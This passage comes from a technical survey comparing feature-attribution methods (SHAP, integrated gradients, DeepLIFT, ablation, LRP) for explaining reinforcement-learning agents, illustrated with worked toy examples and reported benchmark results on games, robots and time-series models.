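NetEase, the company behind the benchmark, also used TabularSHAP to debug computer-controlled players in an action game. Expert players use a particular skill immediately after one attack, but the agents attacked twice before using it. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers then found a bug that made the game treat an agent as airborne after an attack. After they fixed it, the agents learned the expert combination. This is more convincing than a good fidelity score, because acting on the explanation changed the behaviour. However, the case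 was fairly easy, since an unavailable skill is an obvious possible cause.

### Reconstructing an agent's moves

In their 2020 study of action reconstruction, Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about perturbation methods. They tested whether attributions contain enough information to predict an agent's actions. For each object in the game, such as a piece of food in Pac-Man, the program scores every action and casts one vote for the highest-scoring one. Only objects within a certain distance of the agent count, and the action with the most votes is the reconstruction. Agreement is the share of frames in which the reconstruction matches the agent's real action.

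The table gives the agreement at whichever distance limit worked best for each method:

| Game | Ablation | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid of zeros and ones | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

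Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are significantly better suited to the task. Their results support this strongly only for the grid version of Pac-Man, where the gradient methods did little better than guessing among four moves. Ablation did only slightly better than the plain gradient in Breakout, and did worse in Space Invaders.

The grid's binary inputs probably explain much of ablation's lead. Each input is 1 if an object is present and 0 if it is not. Setting one food input to zero produces an ordinary game state in which Pac-Man has already eaten that piece. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in that input, which never happens in the game. Integrated gradients started from an all-zero grid, with no walls and no Pac-Man, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is not a meaningful game state.

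The basketball game in XRL-Bench fits this explanation, because its observations include categories such as a player's identity, and perturbation saliency did comparatively well there. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since perturbation methods were strongest in both on a policy whose inputs included categories or binary values. Neither study tested this explanation directly, so it remains a hypothesis.

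The reconstruction measure also has a flaw, because it tests the voting rule along with the attributions. At (0.74, 1, 1), the bird's flap logit is 1.48 and its wait logit is 1.5, so the bird waits. Distance and speed both make flapping more likely, so both would vote to flap. The reconstruction would be wrong even though the attributions are right, because the votes leave out the bird's tendency to wait when both features are at baseline. The votes also ignore the size of each attribution, so three weak reasons to go left would outvote one strong reason to go right.

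### How a test can choose the winner

Most fidelity tests change the input and check whether the scores predicted the effect. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity that makes this explicit. If I is the list of changes subtracted from the features and φ is the list of attributions per unit of change, then

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

The sum is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual drop. The average runs over whatever changes the tester chooses, and that choice can determine which method wins. For the bird at (1, 1, 1), with the flap logit minus the wait logit as the target output, different changes lead to these results:

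| Change to distance and speed | Scores with zero infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny random changes | The gradient, (2, 1) |
| Replacing one at a time with zero | Feature ablation, (1, 1) |
| Replacing both with zero | Any scores that add up to 1, including those from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. That probably influenced the XRL-Bench results too, where TabularLIME had the best PGI and PGU in both Lunar Lander and the basketball game. TabularLIME fits its scores to the network's outputs on altered inputs, and PGI and PGU test scores in much the same way.

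Tests that delete features one after another have a similar bias at first. If the test replaces features with zero, the feature with the highest zero-ablation score is by definition the one whose deletion alone lowers the output most. But ablation's advantage can disappear after the first deletion. Suppose a robot's braking command is 0.9 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 × x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are redundant obstacle sensors and all three inputs are 1. Ablation gives the inputs scores of (0, 0, 0.1), while their Shapley values are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

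| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 |

A lower average is better, so Shapley values win clearly. Yet ablation was right that losing one obstacle sensor would not affect the brakes.

Like ablation, deletion tests create unfamiliar inputs, so a drop in output may only reflect that unfamiliarity. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses this by training a new model after each round of deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, but for a policy it has the same drawbacks as retraining without a feature, because it takes a lot of computation and describes a network other than the one being explained.

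Using several tests helps, but the tests may disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular fidelity measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest on one measure often comes last on another.

### Comparing explanations with expectations

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* compares explanations with what experts would expect, which avoids artificial deletions. Its agent decides which of eight products a household-appliance factory should make next. The reward function penalises low stocks of products in demand and the effort of switching between products. The researchers therefore expected low stock of a product to favour making it, and expected the agent to keep making the same product unless another was more urgent.

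Researchers applied DeepSHAP and gradient times input to 103 decisions. For product 5, which the factory made most often, the two methods largely agreed. Gradient times input gave a score of −0.17 to the product's own stock and 0.10 to having just made it, and DeepSHAP gave scores with the same signs. For products the agent rarely chose, gradient times input gave scores too small to interpret, and in a second week of production some of its results contradicted expectations. DeepSHAP matched expectations more often, and the researchers preferred it.

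Part of this difference arises because gradient times input gives zero attribution to any input that is zero. The network receives the last product as a list of zeros and a single one, so this method cannot show that the agent chose product 5 partly because it had *not* just made product 8. DeepSHAP can show this effect because it compares the input with other observations, and the effect appears in its plot for product 5.

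An explanation can match expert expectations and still be unfaithful to the policy. If the agent had learned a bad rule, a faithful explanation would contradict the experts. The expectations were also hard to contradict. If the agent continued with a well-stocked product, the researchers could say that it was avoiding a switch, and if it changed products, that it was responding to demand.

### A low score for a useful input

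*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares Shapley-based scores with the effect of removing information from agents that defend a simulated factory's computer network. The agents can analyse a computer, stop malicious processes, restore it to a safe state or set up decoys. They observe what access the attacker has to each computer and whether the attacker has scanned it. Two agents that faced an attacker with inside knowledge also observed whether their previous action had succeeded.

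SHAP, a widely used library for estimating Shapley values, ranked the success of the previous action last for both agents. But without this information, their average reward fell from about −14 to −30 for one agent and from −13 to −41 for the other. (Rewards are never positive in this task, so 0 is a perfect result.)

The two results are compatible. SHAP explains the neural network's outputs, while Foley and colleagues measured reward over entire episodes. Knowing whether the last action worked may matter only occasionally, for example when an attempt to remove the attacker from a computer fails. An average over many decisions would give little weight to these occasions, but a single failure that the agent doesn't detect can reduce its reward for the rest of the episode. In the agent that read the computer network's state as individual bits, the ranking also compared this one input with two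 groups of 26, so it could come last even if it had more influence than the average bit.

### Agreement about objects

Individual pixels may be the wrong level for comparing the methods' agreement. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) summed the pixel scores within each object and tracked each object's share of the total during training. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which, like DeepLIFT, passes scores back through the network layer by layer. They repeated the main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency.

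In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN had about 60% of their LRP scores on the bricks at the end of training, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. With all four attribution methods, the scores showed that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks, and they generally followed similar trends during training. The exact shares differed. For A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods, possibly because it spread scores from nearby objects.

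Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary deletion test, because all the agents faced the same unfamiliar bricks and only those with high brick scores failed. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any agent.

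The methods disagreed more about the background. In a custom version of Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency each put more than 60% of their scores on pixels outside the game's objects, while LRP put far less there. Beylier and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer LRP, but that is questionable because a map that concentrates on objects looks sensible to people whether or not the network relies on them.

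Another test used a custom version of Pong with two balls and varied the rewards for hitting each one. All four methods agreed on which ball mattered more to each group of agents. When the agents could reach only one of the two, they usually went for the ball with the higher LRP score. The choice of method seems to matter little for broad questions such as which ball matters more, but the exact percentages need more caution.

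### Changing the game itself

Researchers can avoid unrealistic images by changing the game's state and rendering a new frame from it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* used this approach to test a popular claim about Breakout, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which seems to support the claim.

If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on moving left and more salient on moving right. When they mirrored the original scene, including the ball and paddle, the highlight did not reappear in the matching place. They concluded that the highlight depended heavily on location, so it wasn't good evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

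The saliency map may still be accurate despite this result. The network may have responded to those pixels in that position, and people may have misinterpreted that response. The study recommends turning such interpretations into claims that an experiment can contradict, by stating what the agent has learned about a salient group of objects and what behaviour should follow.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automated a similar check in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. Their system uses a language model to explain a policy's decision, based on SHAP scores and other tools. It then splits the explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy again, and drops or rewrites those that fail. For example, to test the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to mine iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

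Kim and colleagues tested the system on three policies in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. One policy sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, another language model predicted what the policy would do in five edited states. These predictions were right 46% of the time with the checks and 17% without them. When the model that wrote the explanations reflected on its drafts without running the policy, 18% were right. These figures measure the whole system, not the accuracy of SHAP alone. The unchecked explanations scored 99% for fluency, which shows that an explanation can sound convincing and still be a poor guide to what the policy will do.

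Editing the state has the same weakness as feature ablation. The system can reject a claim that a feature is critical if removing that feature leaves the action unchanged, so it could reject a correct claim about one of two redundant sensors.

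## Why timing-sensitive tasks defeat methods that work elsewhere

In a timing-sensitive task, the right action fails if the agent takes it a few steps too early or too late. Flappy Bird, one such task, is the only game in XRL-Bench where DeepSHAP and the gradient methods produced reversed results on the zero-replacement test. Timing is the obvious possible cause, but other peculiarities of the game could produce the same result.

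### Three frames of a fall

Suppose the toy bird falls at a constant speed, with v = 1 and the score s unchanged, and drops from d = 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. The target output is the flap logit minus the wait logit, which equals max(0, 2d + v − 2) − 0.5. With a zero baseline, the scores for (d, v) are:

| d | Action | Flap minus wait | Gradient | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Feature ablation | Shapley values |
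|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | wait | −0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.6 | wait | −0.3 | (2, 1) | (0.11, 0.09) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 0.8 | flap | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (0.37, 0.23) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3) |

At d = 0.4 the ReLU is off, and every method gives distance and speed a score of zero, even though distance will soon determine when the bird flaps. The bird starts to flap when d passes 0.75, between the last two frames, but the gradient is the same in both. The other scores grow without marking the point where the action changes.

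The baseline methods also give speed between 38% and 50% of the credit for the flap. This reasonably explains why the bird flaps at all, because at this distance a speed below 0.9 would not be enough. But the speed was 1 in every frame, so it can't explain why the bird flapped in this frame and not the one before.

### The previous frame as the baseline

To explain the timing of the flap, an analyst can again use an earlier observation as the baseline, here the previous frame, (0.6, 1). DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ablation and Shapley values then all attribute 0.4, the whole change in the target output, to distance and 0 to speed. They must agree because only distance changed. The plain gradient doesn't use a baseline, so it is still (2, 1), but multiplying it by the change in each feature also gives (0.4, 0).

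Why the bird flapped and why it flapped at that moment are different questions. It flapped because it was well below the gap and falling fast, and it did so in this frame rather than the last one because it had dropped further in between.

Subtracting one frame's zero-baseline scores from the next frame's doesn't answer "Why now?" well, because it can credit a feature that hasn't changed. For the bird, the DeepLIFT difference is 0.26 for distance and 0.14 for speed, so speed gets about a third of the credit without having changed. With Shapley values, it gets half. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) proves that such differences add up to the change in the prediction if the method is linear and complete and the baseline is fixed. The bird's differences do add up to the correct total of 0.4, even though they credit speed.

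Kim and colleagues work on models that monitor patients, where a predicted sepsis risk of 50% suggests improvement if the earlier prediction was 90%, but deterioration if it was 10%. They explain the change in the model's output, which they calculate by subtracting its prediction for an earlier window of readings from its prediction for a later one. Their method, SWING, is a version of integrated gradients that uses the preceding window as the baseline and follows a path through the recorded windows in between, so it computes gradients near inputs that actually occurred. *DeltaSHAP* adapts Shapley values to the same problem.

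The previous-frame baseline has limits too. If the bird had dropped from 0.8 to 1, distance would again get a score of 0.4, although the bird would have flapped at both distances. An analyst needs to report the target output alongside the scores, because only the output's change from −0.3 to 0.1 shows that the action changed. If the game runs so fast that d grows by 0.01 per frame, the last frame before the flap accounts for a change of only 0.02. A baseline from ten frames earlier would be more informative.

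Some of the timing may also be due to chance. The softmax probability of flapping is 43% at d = 0.6 and 52% at d = 0.8. If the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, the frame in which it flaps is largely random, and no attribution on the network can explain the part due to chance.

### Rare decisions and fatal mistakes

An average over all decisions can rank the feature behind a rare but decisive action too low, because frequent decisions dominate it. Suppose the bird waits ten times for every flap. One feature scores 0.05 when the bird waits and 0 when it flaps, and another scores 0.4 when it flaps and 0 when it waits. Their averages are 0.045 and 0.036, so the feature that triggers the flap ranks second.

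Averaging over the flaps alone would fix this example, but waiting can also be the decisive choice, for instance when a flap would send the bird into the upper pipe. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) offers a better way to select frames. It defines critical states as those in which the choice of action dramatically changes the chance of success, and identifies them by finding where the Q-values of the available actions vary most. An analyst could average attributions over these states only. However, the selection depends on the accuracy of the network's Q-values. If an agent fails because its Q-values don't reflect the danger of a state, this method won't select that state.

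Rare mistakes also weaken any fidelity test that counts matching actions. Suppose a game lasts 550 frames and needs 50 flaps, each at exactly the right moment. If hiding a feature makes the agent miss 5% of its flaps, its actions still match the original ones in about 99.5% of frames, but the agent's chance of surviving to the end is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The feature would therefore be rated nearly irrelevant by a test based on actions but vital by one based on returns.

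### Timing that lies between the frames

Many policies have to compute timing from the difference between frames. If a ball was 3 units from the paddle in the previous frame and is 2 units away now, it will arrive in two frames. Replacing the newer distance with the older one makes the ball appear stationary.

Kim and colleagues measured how unrealistic different replacements are in hospital data, using the error of a model that generates plausible readings. The error was 0.84 for zeros, 0.22 for averages and 0.09 for repeating the last value. Repeating the last value is the most realistic of the three, but it can still erase the motion a policy relies on, as in the ball example.

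Integrated gradients has a different problem, which *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes for time series in general. With a zero baseline, every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input is a scaled-down copy of the input. Halfway along, the two distances are 1.5 and 1, so the ball would still arrive in two frames, as it would at every other point except the baseline itself. Integrated gradients therefore never evaluates the policy on a ball that arrives sooner or later, even though the policy has to judge arrival time.

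Their repair, also called TIMING, keeps random stretches of the input at their actual values and scales only the rest:

point on the path = α(M × x) + (1 − M) × x

M is 1 for the values that the program scales and 0 for those it holds fixed. If it holds the older distance at 3 and scales the newer one from 0 to 2, the arrival time goes from 0 to 2 frames. TIMING averages the resulting scores over many random choices of M. The averaged scores no longer satisfy completeness, because each choice of M amounts to a different baseline.

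Neighbouring frames also repeat much of the same information. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) treat each feature at each time step as a separate player when calculating Shapley values for forecasting models. They found that replacing one value at a time undervalues such redundant inputs, as it did with the two obstacle sensors, and that Shapley values produced more reliable rankings.

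*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) goes further, arguing that any method that gives each feature one score per time step fails by construction, because temporal models depend on how a value at one time affects values at another. It argues that methods designed for time series have the same flaw. In the ball example, no division of credit between the two distances reveals that the policy responds to arrival time.

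But the objection is weaker if the analyst chooses better features. A short conversion step before the network could calculate the two distances from the ball's current distance and speed, and the analyst could then attribute the action to the current distance and speed. Halving the speed gives distances of 2.5 and 2, which is an ordinary observation, and doubles the arrival time to four frames. This works only if someone already knows which relation matters.

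### Inputs that survive only in memory

A policy with memory can act on something that is no longer visible. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) uses a version of Flappy Bird that hides everything in front of and behind the bird. To flap at the right time, the agent has to remember where the pipes were and how long ago it last saw them. A saliency map of the current frame can't highlight a pipe that is hidden when the agent has to act. It also can't show how long ago the agent saw the pipe, because no single frame contains that information.

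Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, measure how far back a policy looks. They compute the gradients of the policy's outputs with respect to earlier observations and summarise them as an average delay:

range = Σ_t w_t(T − t) / Σ_t w_t

T is the last step of the window, and w_t is the average size of the gradients of later outputs with respect to the observation at step t. The range grew with k in a task where the agent must repeat what it observed k steps ago. It was also longer in a version of Cart Pole that hides part of the state than in the ordinary version.

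Unlike most saliency studies, this one checked its measure against behaviour. The researchers rebuilt the policy's memory from only its last few observations, and returns recovered once the number of observations exceeded the measured range. The trend is more trustworthy than the individual numbers, because the paper gives the range of the same type of network on ordinary Cart Pole as about 3 in one place and about 10 in another. The range can also mislead because it is an average. A policy that relies equally on observations from 1 and 19 steps ago has a range of 10, although it uses nothing from 10 steps ago.

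The range shows how far back inputs affect a policy's action, but not which features matter. Identifying those features requires attributing the action to every feature at every earlier step, and gradients tend to shrink as they propagate back through a recurrent network. *Not Just a Black Box* suggests that DeepLIFT can still work when the gradients of memory gates have vanished. The time-series tests described below provide mixed evidence for this.

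### Flappy Bird in XRL-Bench

The Flappy Bird agent in Xiong and colleagues' benchmark is a deep Q-network with 12 input features and two actions. As before, a good ranking has a low AIM, an AUM well above its AIM, and a PGI above its PGU.

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.331 | 0.566 | 3.02 | 1.69 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.542 | 0.472 | 2.97 | 1.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.609 | 0.511 | 3.10 | 1.74 |
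| GradientSHAP | 0.631 | 0.517 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| TabularLIME | 0.559 | 0.511 | 3.02 | 2.04 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.584 | 0.565 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| SARFA | 0.593 | 0.573 | 2.60 | 2.67 |

The agent kept its original action 54% of the time when the program replaced DeepSHAP's highest-ranked features with zeros (AIM), but only 47% of the time when it replaced the lowest-ranked ones (AUM). A good ranking would give the reverse, because removing important features should change the action more often. Every other method except TabularSHAP, the tree surrogate, had the same problem. (The paper's text gives AUM as higher than AIM for these methods, but its table shows the opposite.) DeepSHAP also had the most stable explanations of the seven methods in this game, so stable explanations did not guarantee a good ranking.

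Xiong and colleagues point to an imbalance in the data, in which waiting outnumbers flapping by about 10 to 1. If the test used frames in that proportion and the zeros had made the agent wait every time, its actions would have matched the originals in about 91% of frames. The actual match rates are much lower, so the zeros must often have made a waiting bird flap. With DeepSHAP's lowest-ranked features, for example, the action changed in 53% of cases, and flaps that turned into waits can account for at most 9 percentage points of this.

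The test therefore mostly measures which features keep the bird waiting when the others are intact, and this applies to TabularSHAP's success too. Zeroing its highest-ranked features changed the action 67% of the time, and at least 58 of those percentage points came from waits that turned into flaps. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the trees captured what determines when the bird flaps.

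The noise test results are evidence against a general failure. Integrated gradients had the highest PGI, followed closely by DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. All three correctly identified the features to which the network's output was most sensitive. Only perturbation saliency and SARFA, which measure changes across all the actions, failed this test as well. Adding a little noise keeps the observation close to a real one, whereas replacing features with zeros may place a pipe at the edge of the screen or stop the bird in mid-air.

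Cart Pole is a useful comparison because it also has two actions and ends quickly if the agent reacts badly. But its agent has to push in both directions to keep the pole upright, so neither action dominates as much. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients clearly passed the zero-replacement test in Cart Pole. This suggests that the action imbalance and the zeros explain much of the trouble in Flappy Bird, though a push that comes one step late may also do less harm in Cart Pole.

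No published test seems to separate these causes, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could report the results for flaps and waits separately, fill in values from recorded frames instead of zeros, and count a flap as a match if it comes within a frame or two of the original. If the methods still failed on the flaps, timing would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Importance and return in fragile tasks

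Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the features with the highest Shapley values are also the ones an agent needs. They estimated the values with KernelSHAP on six simulated tasks with continuous actions: a lunar lander and five robots that have to move forward as fast as possible.

Engelhardt and colleagues began with the background data, the recorded observations that supply values for absent features. They reduced recordings of ten episodes to between 1 and 100 observations, either by random sampling or by clustering similar observations and using the cluster centres. They compared the resulting scores with those from 1,000 background observations. With sampling, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Clustering was more accurate. For the lunar lander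 with 20 observations, their fitted curves give an error of about 0.11 standard deviations of the command with sampling and 0.045 with clustering. They consider as few as five observations sufficient, which saves a lot of time because the full calculation can take hours.

This shows that the scores settle quickly, but it doesn't show that they describe the policy correctly. A cluster centre is an average, so it may be a pose that the robot never adopts. With only a handful of centres, few can represent the rare moments on which a timing-sensitive task depends.

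For the main experiment, they calculated the importance of each feature j as

importance_j = (1/A) Σ_a (average of |φ_{j,a}|) / σ_a

where A is the number of commands, φ_{j,a} is the feature's Shapley value for command a, and σ_a is the standard deviation of that command. They then replaced the feature with its average value for 100 whole episodes and recorded the agent's return. A strong negative correlation means that hiding an important feature hurts the agent more.

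| Task | Features | Commands | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

The scores are clearly informative in most of these tasks, but the correlations are based on few features. With only eight features, a correlation of −0.83 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to −0.97.

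Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the main exception. Hiding any one of its features drastically reduced the return, whatever the feature's importance score. Because the returns were all about equally bad, they couldn't correlate strongly with any ranking, so the result doesn't show that the ranking was wrong. It does show that the agent could still need a feature with a low score. Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new Hopper agents, with one feature missing from each, and most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. The task therefore doesn't require most of the features, even though the original policy depended on them.

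Videos of the other robots showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. When hiding a feature with a low score led to a very low return, the robot had either fallen over or reached a forbidden state that ended the episode early. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such surprises are more likely in unstable tasks, where a small error can be irreversible, than in Swimmer, whose robot cannot fall. Interactions between features may also contribute, since hiding several apparently unimportant features at once often led to complete failure. Instability can't explain everything, because the correlation was stronger for Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, than for HalfCheetah, where it doesn't.

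Swimmer also depends on timing, because its rear joint has to move in the opposite direction to its front tip. Without the tip's angle, the agent still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent can't use it to distinguish one end from the other. Some episodes went very well and in others the swimmer came to a standstill, so the average return wasn't typical of either group.

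Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against over-interpreting sudden jumps. In Swimmer, the Shapley value of the tip's sideways speed flips from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps, but this doesn't necessarily mean the feature's role has changed. Shapley values add up to the difference between the current command and the average command, so they have to reverse when the command does. If a feature accounts for 80% of a command that goes from 1 to −1 around an average of 0, its score goes from 0.8 to −0.8, and it is just as important as before. The jump shows when the command changed but doesn't explain why, and the last step before the reversal would be a better baseline for explaining that.

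### The right moment but the wrong feature

The most direct comparison of the four families on time-series data comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and Shapley-value sampling, among other methods, on networks that classify artificial time series. Each series had 50 features and 50 time steps, and the researchers knew which values were informative because they had placed the information themselves. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

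The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature in them. For a controller, this would be like learning that something mattered three steps ago but not whether it was the speed or the distance. The choice of method made little difference, but the type of network mattered more, and on LSTMs the scores were hardly better than a random ranking. The maps were accurate when the same data was given as a picture to an ordinary image network, so the information was not too hard to find. Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism as an open question.

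Their remedy scores time steps and features separately. It masks a whole time step and measures how much the saliency map changes. If the step matters, it then masks individual features and multiplies the two scores. For plain gradients, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. These gains are modest, and the method requires much more computation.

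Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, studied delayed effects. Their networks had to change their prediction as soon as a spike appeared in one of three series or, in a harder version, two steps later. The table shows how well each method picked out the responsible spike, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Method | No delay | Two-step delay |
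|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion with realistic values | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

The occlusion methods, which are forms of feature ablation, failed completely. They probably compared predictions at the same step as the spike, before a delayed effect could appear. An analyst who ablates a sensor reading and looks only at the agent's next action would also miss delayed effects.

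WinIT, the method that Leung and colleagues propose, looks at later predictions as well. It defines the importance of a feature at step a for the prediction at step b as

I(a, b) = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b)

where i is the change in the prediction when the program removes the feature over the whole stretch. Removing a stretch prevents the network from recovering the missing value from the next reading. A second model fills the gap with plausible values, and WinIT averages the result over a window of predictions. The window has to be long enough, and with a delay of two steps the scores became reliable once it covered three.

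DeepLIFT's result supports the claim in *Not Just a Black Box* that the method can handle recurrent memory, at least over two steps. But on hospital records covering 48 hours, DeepLIFT and the gradient methods favoured the most recent readings, a bias that Leung and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients.

WinIT and TIMING each did well on those hospital records, but in different tests. Leung and colleagues removed the 50 readings that each method ranked most important for each patient, along with all later readings of the same features, and measured how much the accuracy of a model that predicts deaths fell. The drop was largest for WinIT, at 0.099, compared with 0.020 for integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues replaced readings one at a time with zero and added up the changes in the prediction. TIMING scored 0.366, integrated gradients 0.342 and WinIT 0.020.

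Here too, each test favours certain methods. Removing all readings after the ones a method picks favours methods that pick early readings, because this removes more data. Replacing readings with zeros favours methods that use a zero baseline. TIMING's lead over ordinary integrated gradients is small here, though it was about twofold on data from industrial boilers.

Neither repair has an established record on policies, and WinIT would need adapting because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. A patient's next reading doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so it makes sense to remove an old reading and leave the later ones in place. But if the bird had flapped two frames earlier, every later frame would have been different.

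### A gripper that closed too early

Published cases in which researchers caught an attribution method missing an agent's timing are scarce. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a robot with a timing error, but it looks for the cause inside the network instead of in the observation. A linear detector calculates a failure score from the policy's internal features, and each feature contributes

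w_j(z_j − z̄_j)

where z_j is its current value, z̄_j its average over successful frames and w_j its weight. This is the formula on which the baseline methods agree for any linear target output, with an average successful frame as the baseline.

In one episode, the explanation was that the policy decided to close the gripper before its internal features represented the bowl as within reach, and that they never represented it as grasped. This explains the timing of the decision in terms an engineer can use. A heatmap of the camera image probably would not, because the bowl and the gripper matter whether the robot is early or on time. The explanation covers only what the policy represented, not where the bowl was or which pixels caused the policy's error, and it depends on someone having named the internal features correctly.

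Ruggeri and Russo (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, look at outcomes instead of inputs and predict what will happen at each future step after a given action. For the bird, an analyst could compare the predicted outcomes of flapping now with those of waiting one more frame. If waiting makes a collision likely five steps later, that is a good reason to flap now, but it may not be why the network flapped. Finding that out still requires examining how the network used its inputs.

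## Attributing outcomes across a whole episode

Outcome attribution explains what an agent achieves over an episode, such as its return or its success at a task. An attribution on the network's output can't show whether the action mattered to that result. Some outcome methods divide the result among features, and others identify the stretches of the episode or the single steps that decided it.

### Acting without a feature

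In SVERL's outcome game, the payoff g(S) is the agent's expected return from a state if it knows only the features in S whenever it visits that state. On those visits, it follows the policy that Beechey and colleagues use to explain behaviour, which averages action probabilities over the states that match the known features. In every other state, it follows its original policy with full information, so any change in return comes from what the agent didn't know in that one state.

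One of their examples is a small grid in which each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. A move into a wall costs a point and leaves the agent where it was. The best move is east in state 1, which leads to state 2, and north in states 2, 3 and 4. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it visits state 1 half as often as each of the others. The features are its column and row. These are the results for state 1:

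| What the agent knows | Probability of going east | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 | 0 |
| Row | 1/3 | 4 |
| Column | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

An agent that observes nothing about its state needs seven attempts on average to leave state 1, because it usually walks north into a wall. It then needs three more moves, so its average return is 10 − 7 − 3 = 0. Observing the row narrows the possibilities to states 1 and 2 and reduces the average to three attempts.

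The Shapley values for the return are 4 for the column and 2 for the row. Applying the same formula to the probability of going east gives 0.76 and 0.10. The column therefore gets about eight times as much credit as the row for the agent's behaviour, but only twice as much for the outcome. The ratios differ because raising the probability from 1/7 to 1/3 saves four wasted moves, while raising it from 1/3 to 1, a larger change in behaviour, saves only two.

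The two explanations can also rank features differently. In one state of another grid, Beechey and colleagues found that the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best action, but that both contributed equally to performance. Knowing the column also made the worst action more likely, which offset the column's advantage.

Their 2023 paper includes a second version that hides features in every state instead of just one state. This is closer to withholding a feature for a whole episode, because the agent can't recover the missing information at the next step.

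Outcome scores are as easy to over-interpret as other scores. Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's row and column. Before the error was reported, the 2023 paper had given a plausible explanation for the row's higher score, which was that knowing the row kept the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place.

The scores also describe a hypothetical agent, since the averaged policy is not what the network would do if a sensor failed.

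### Learning the scores with FastSVERL

Exact outcome scores take a lot of computation because every set of known features produces a different policy with its own expected return. Explaining one state with 16 features means evaluating 65,536 policies. Explaining all 175,000 states of the small Minesweeper game would take about 11.5 billion evaluations, each of which may require many simulated games.

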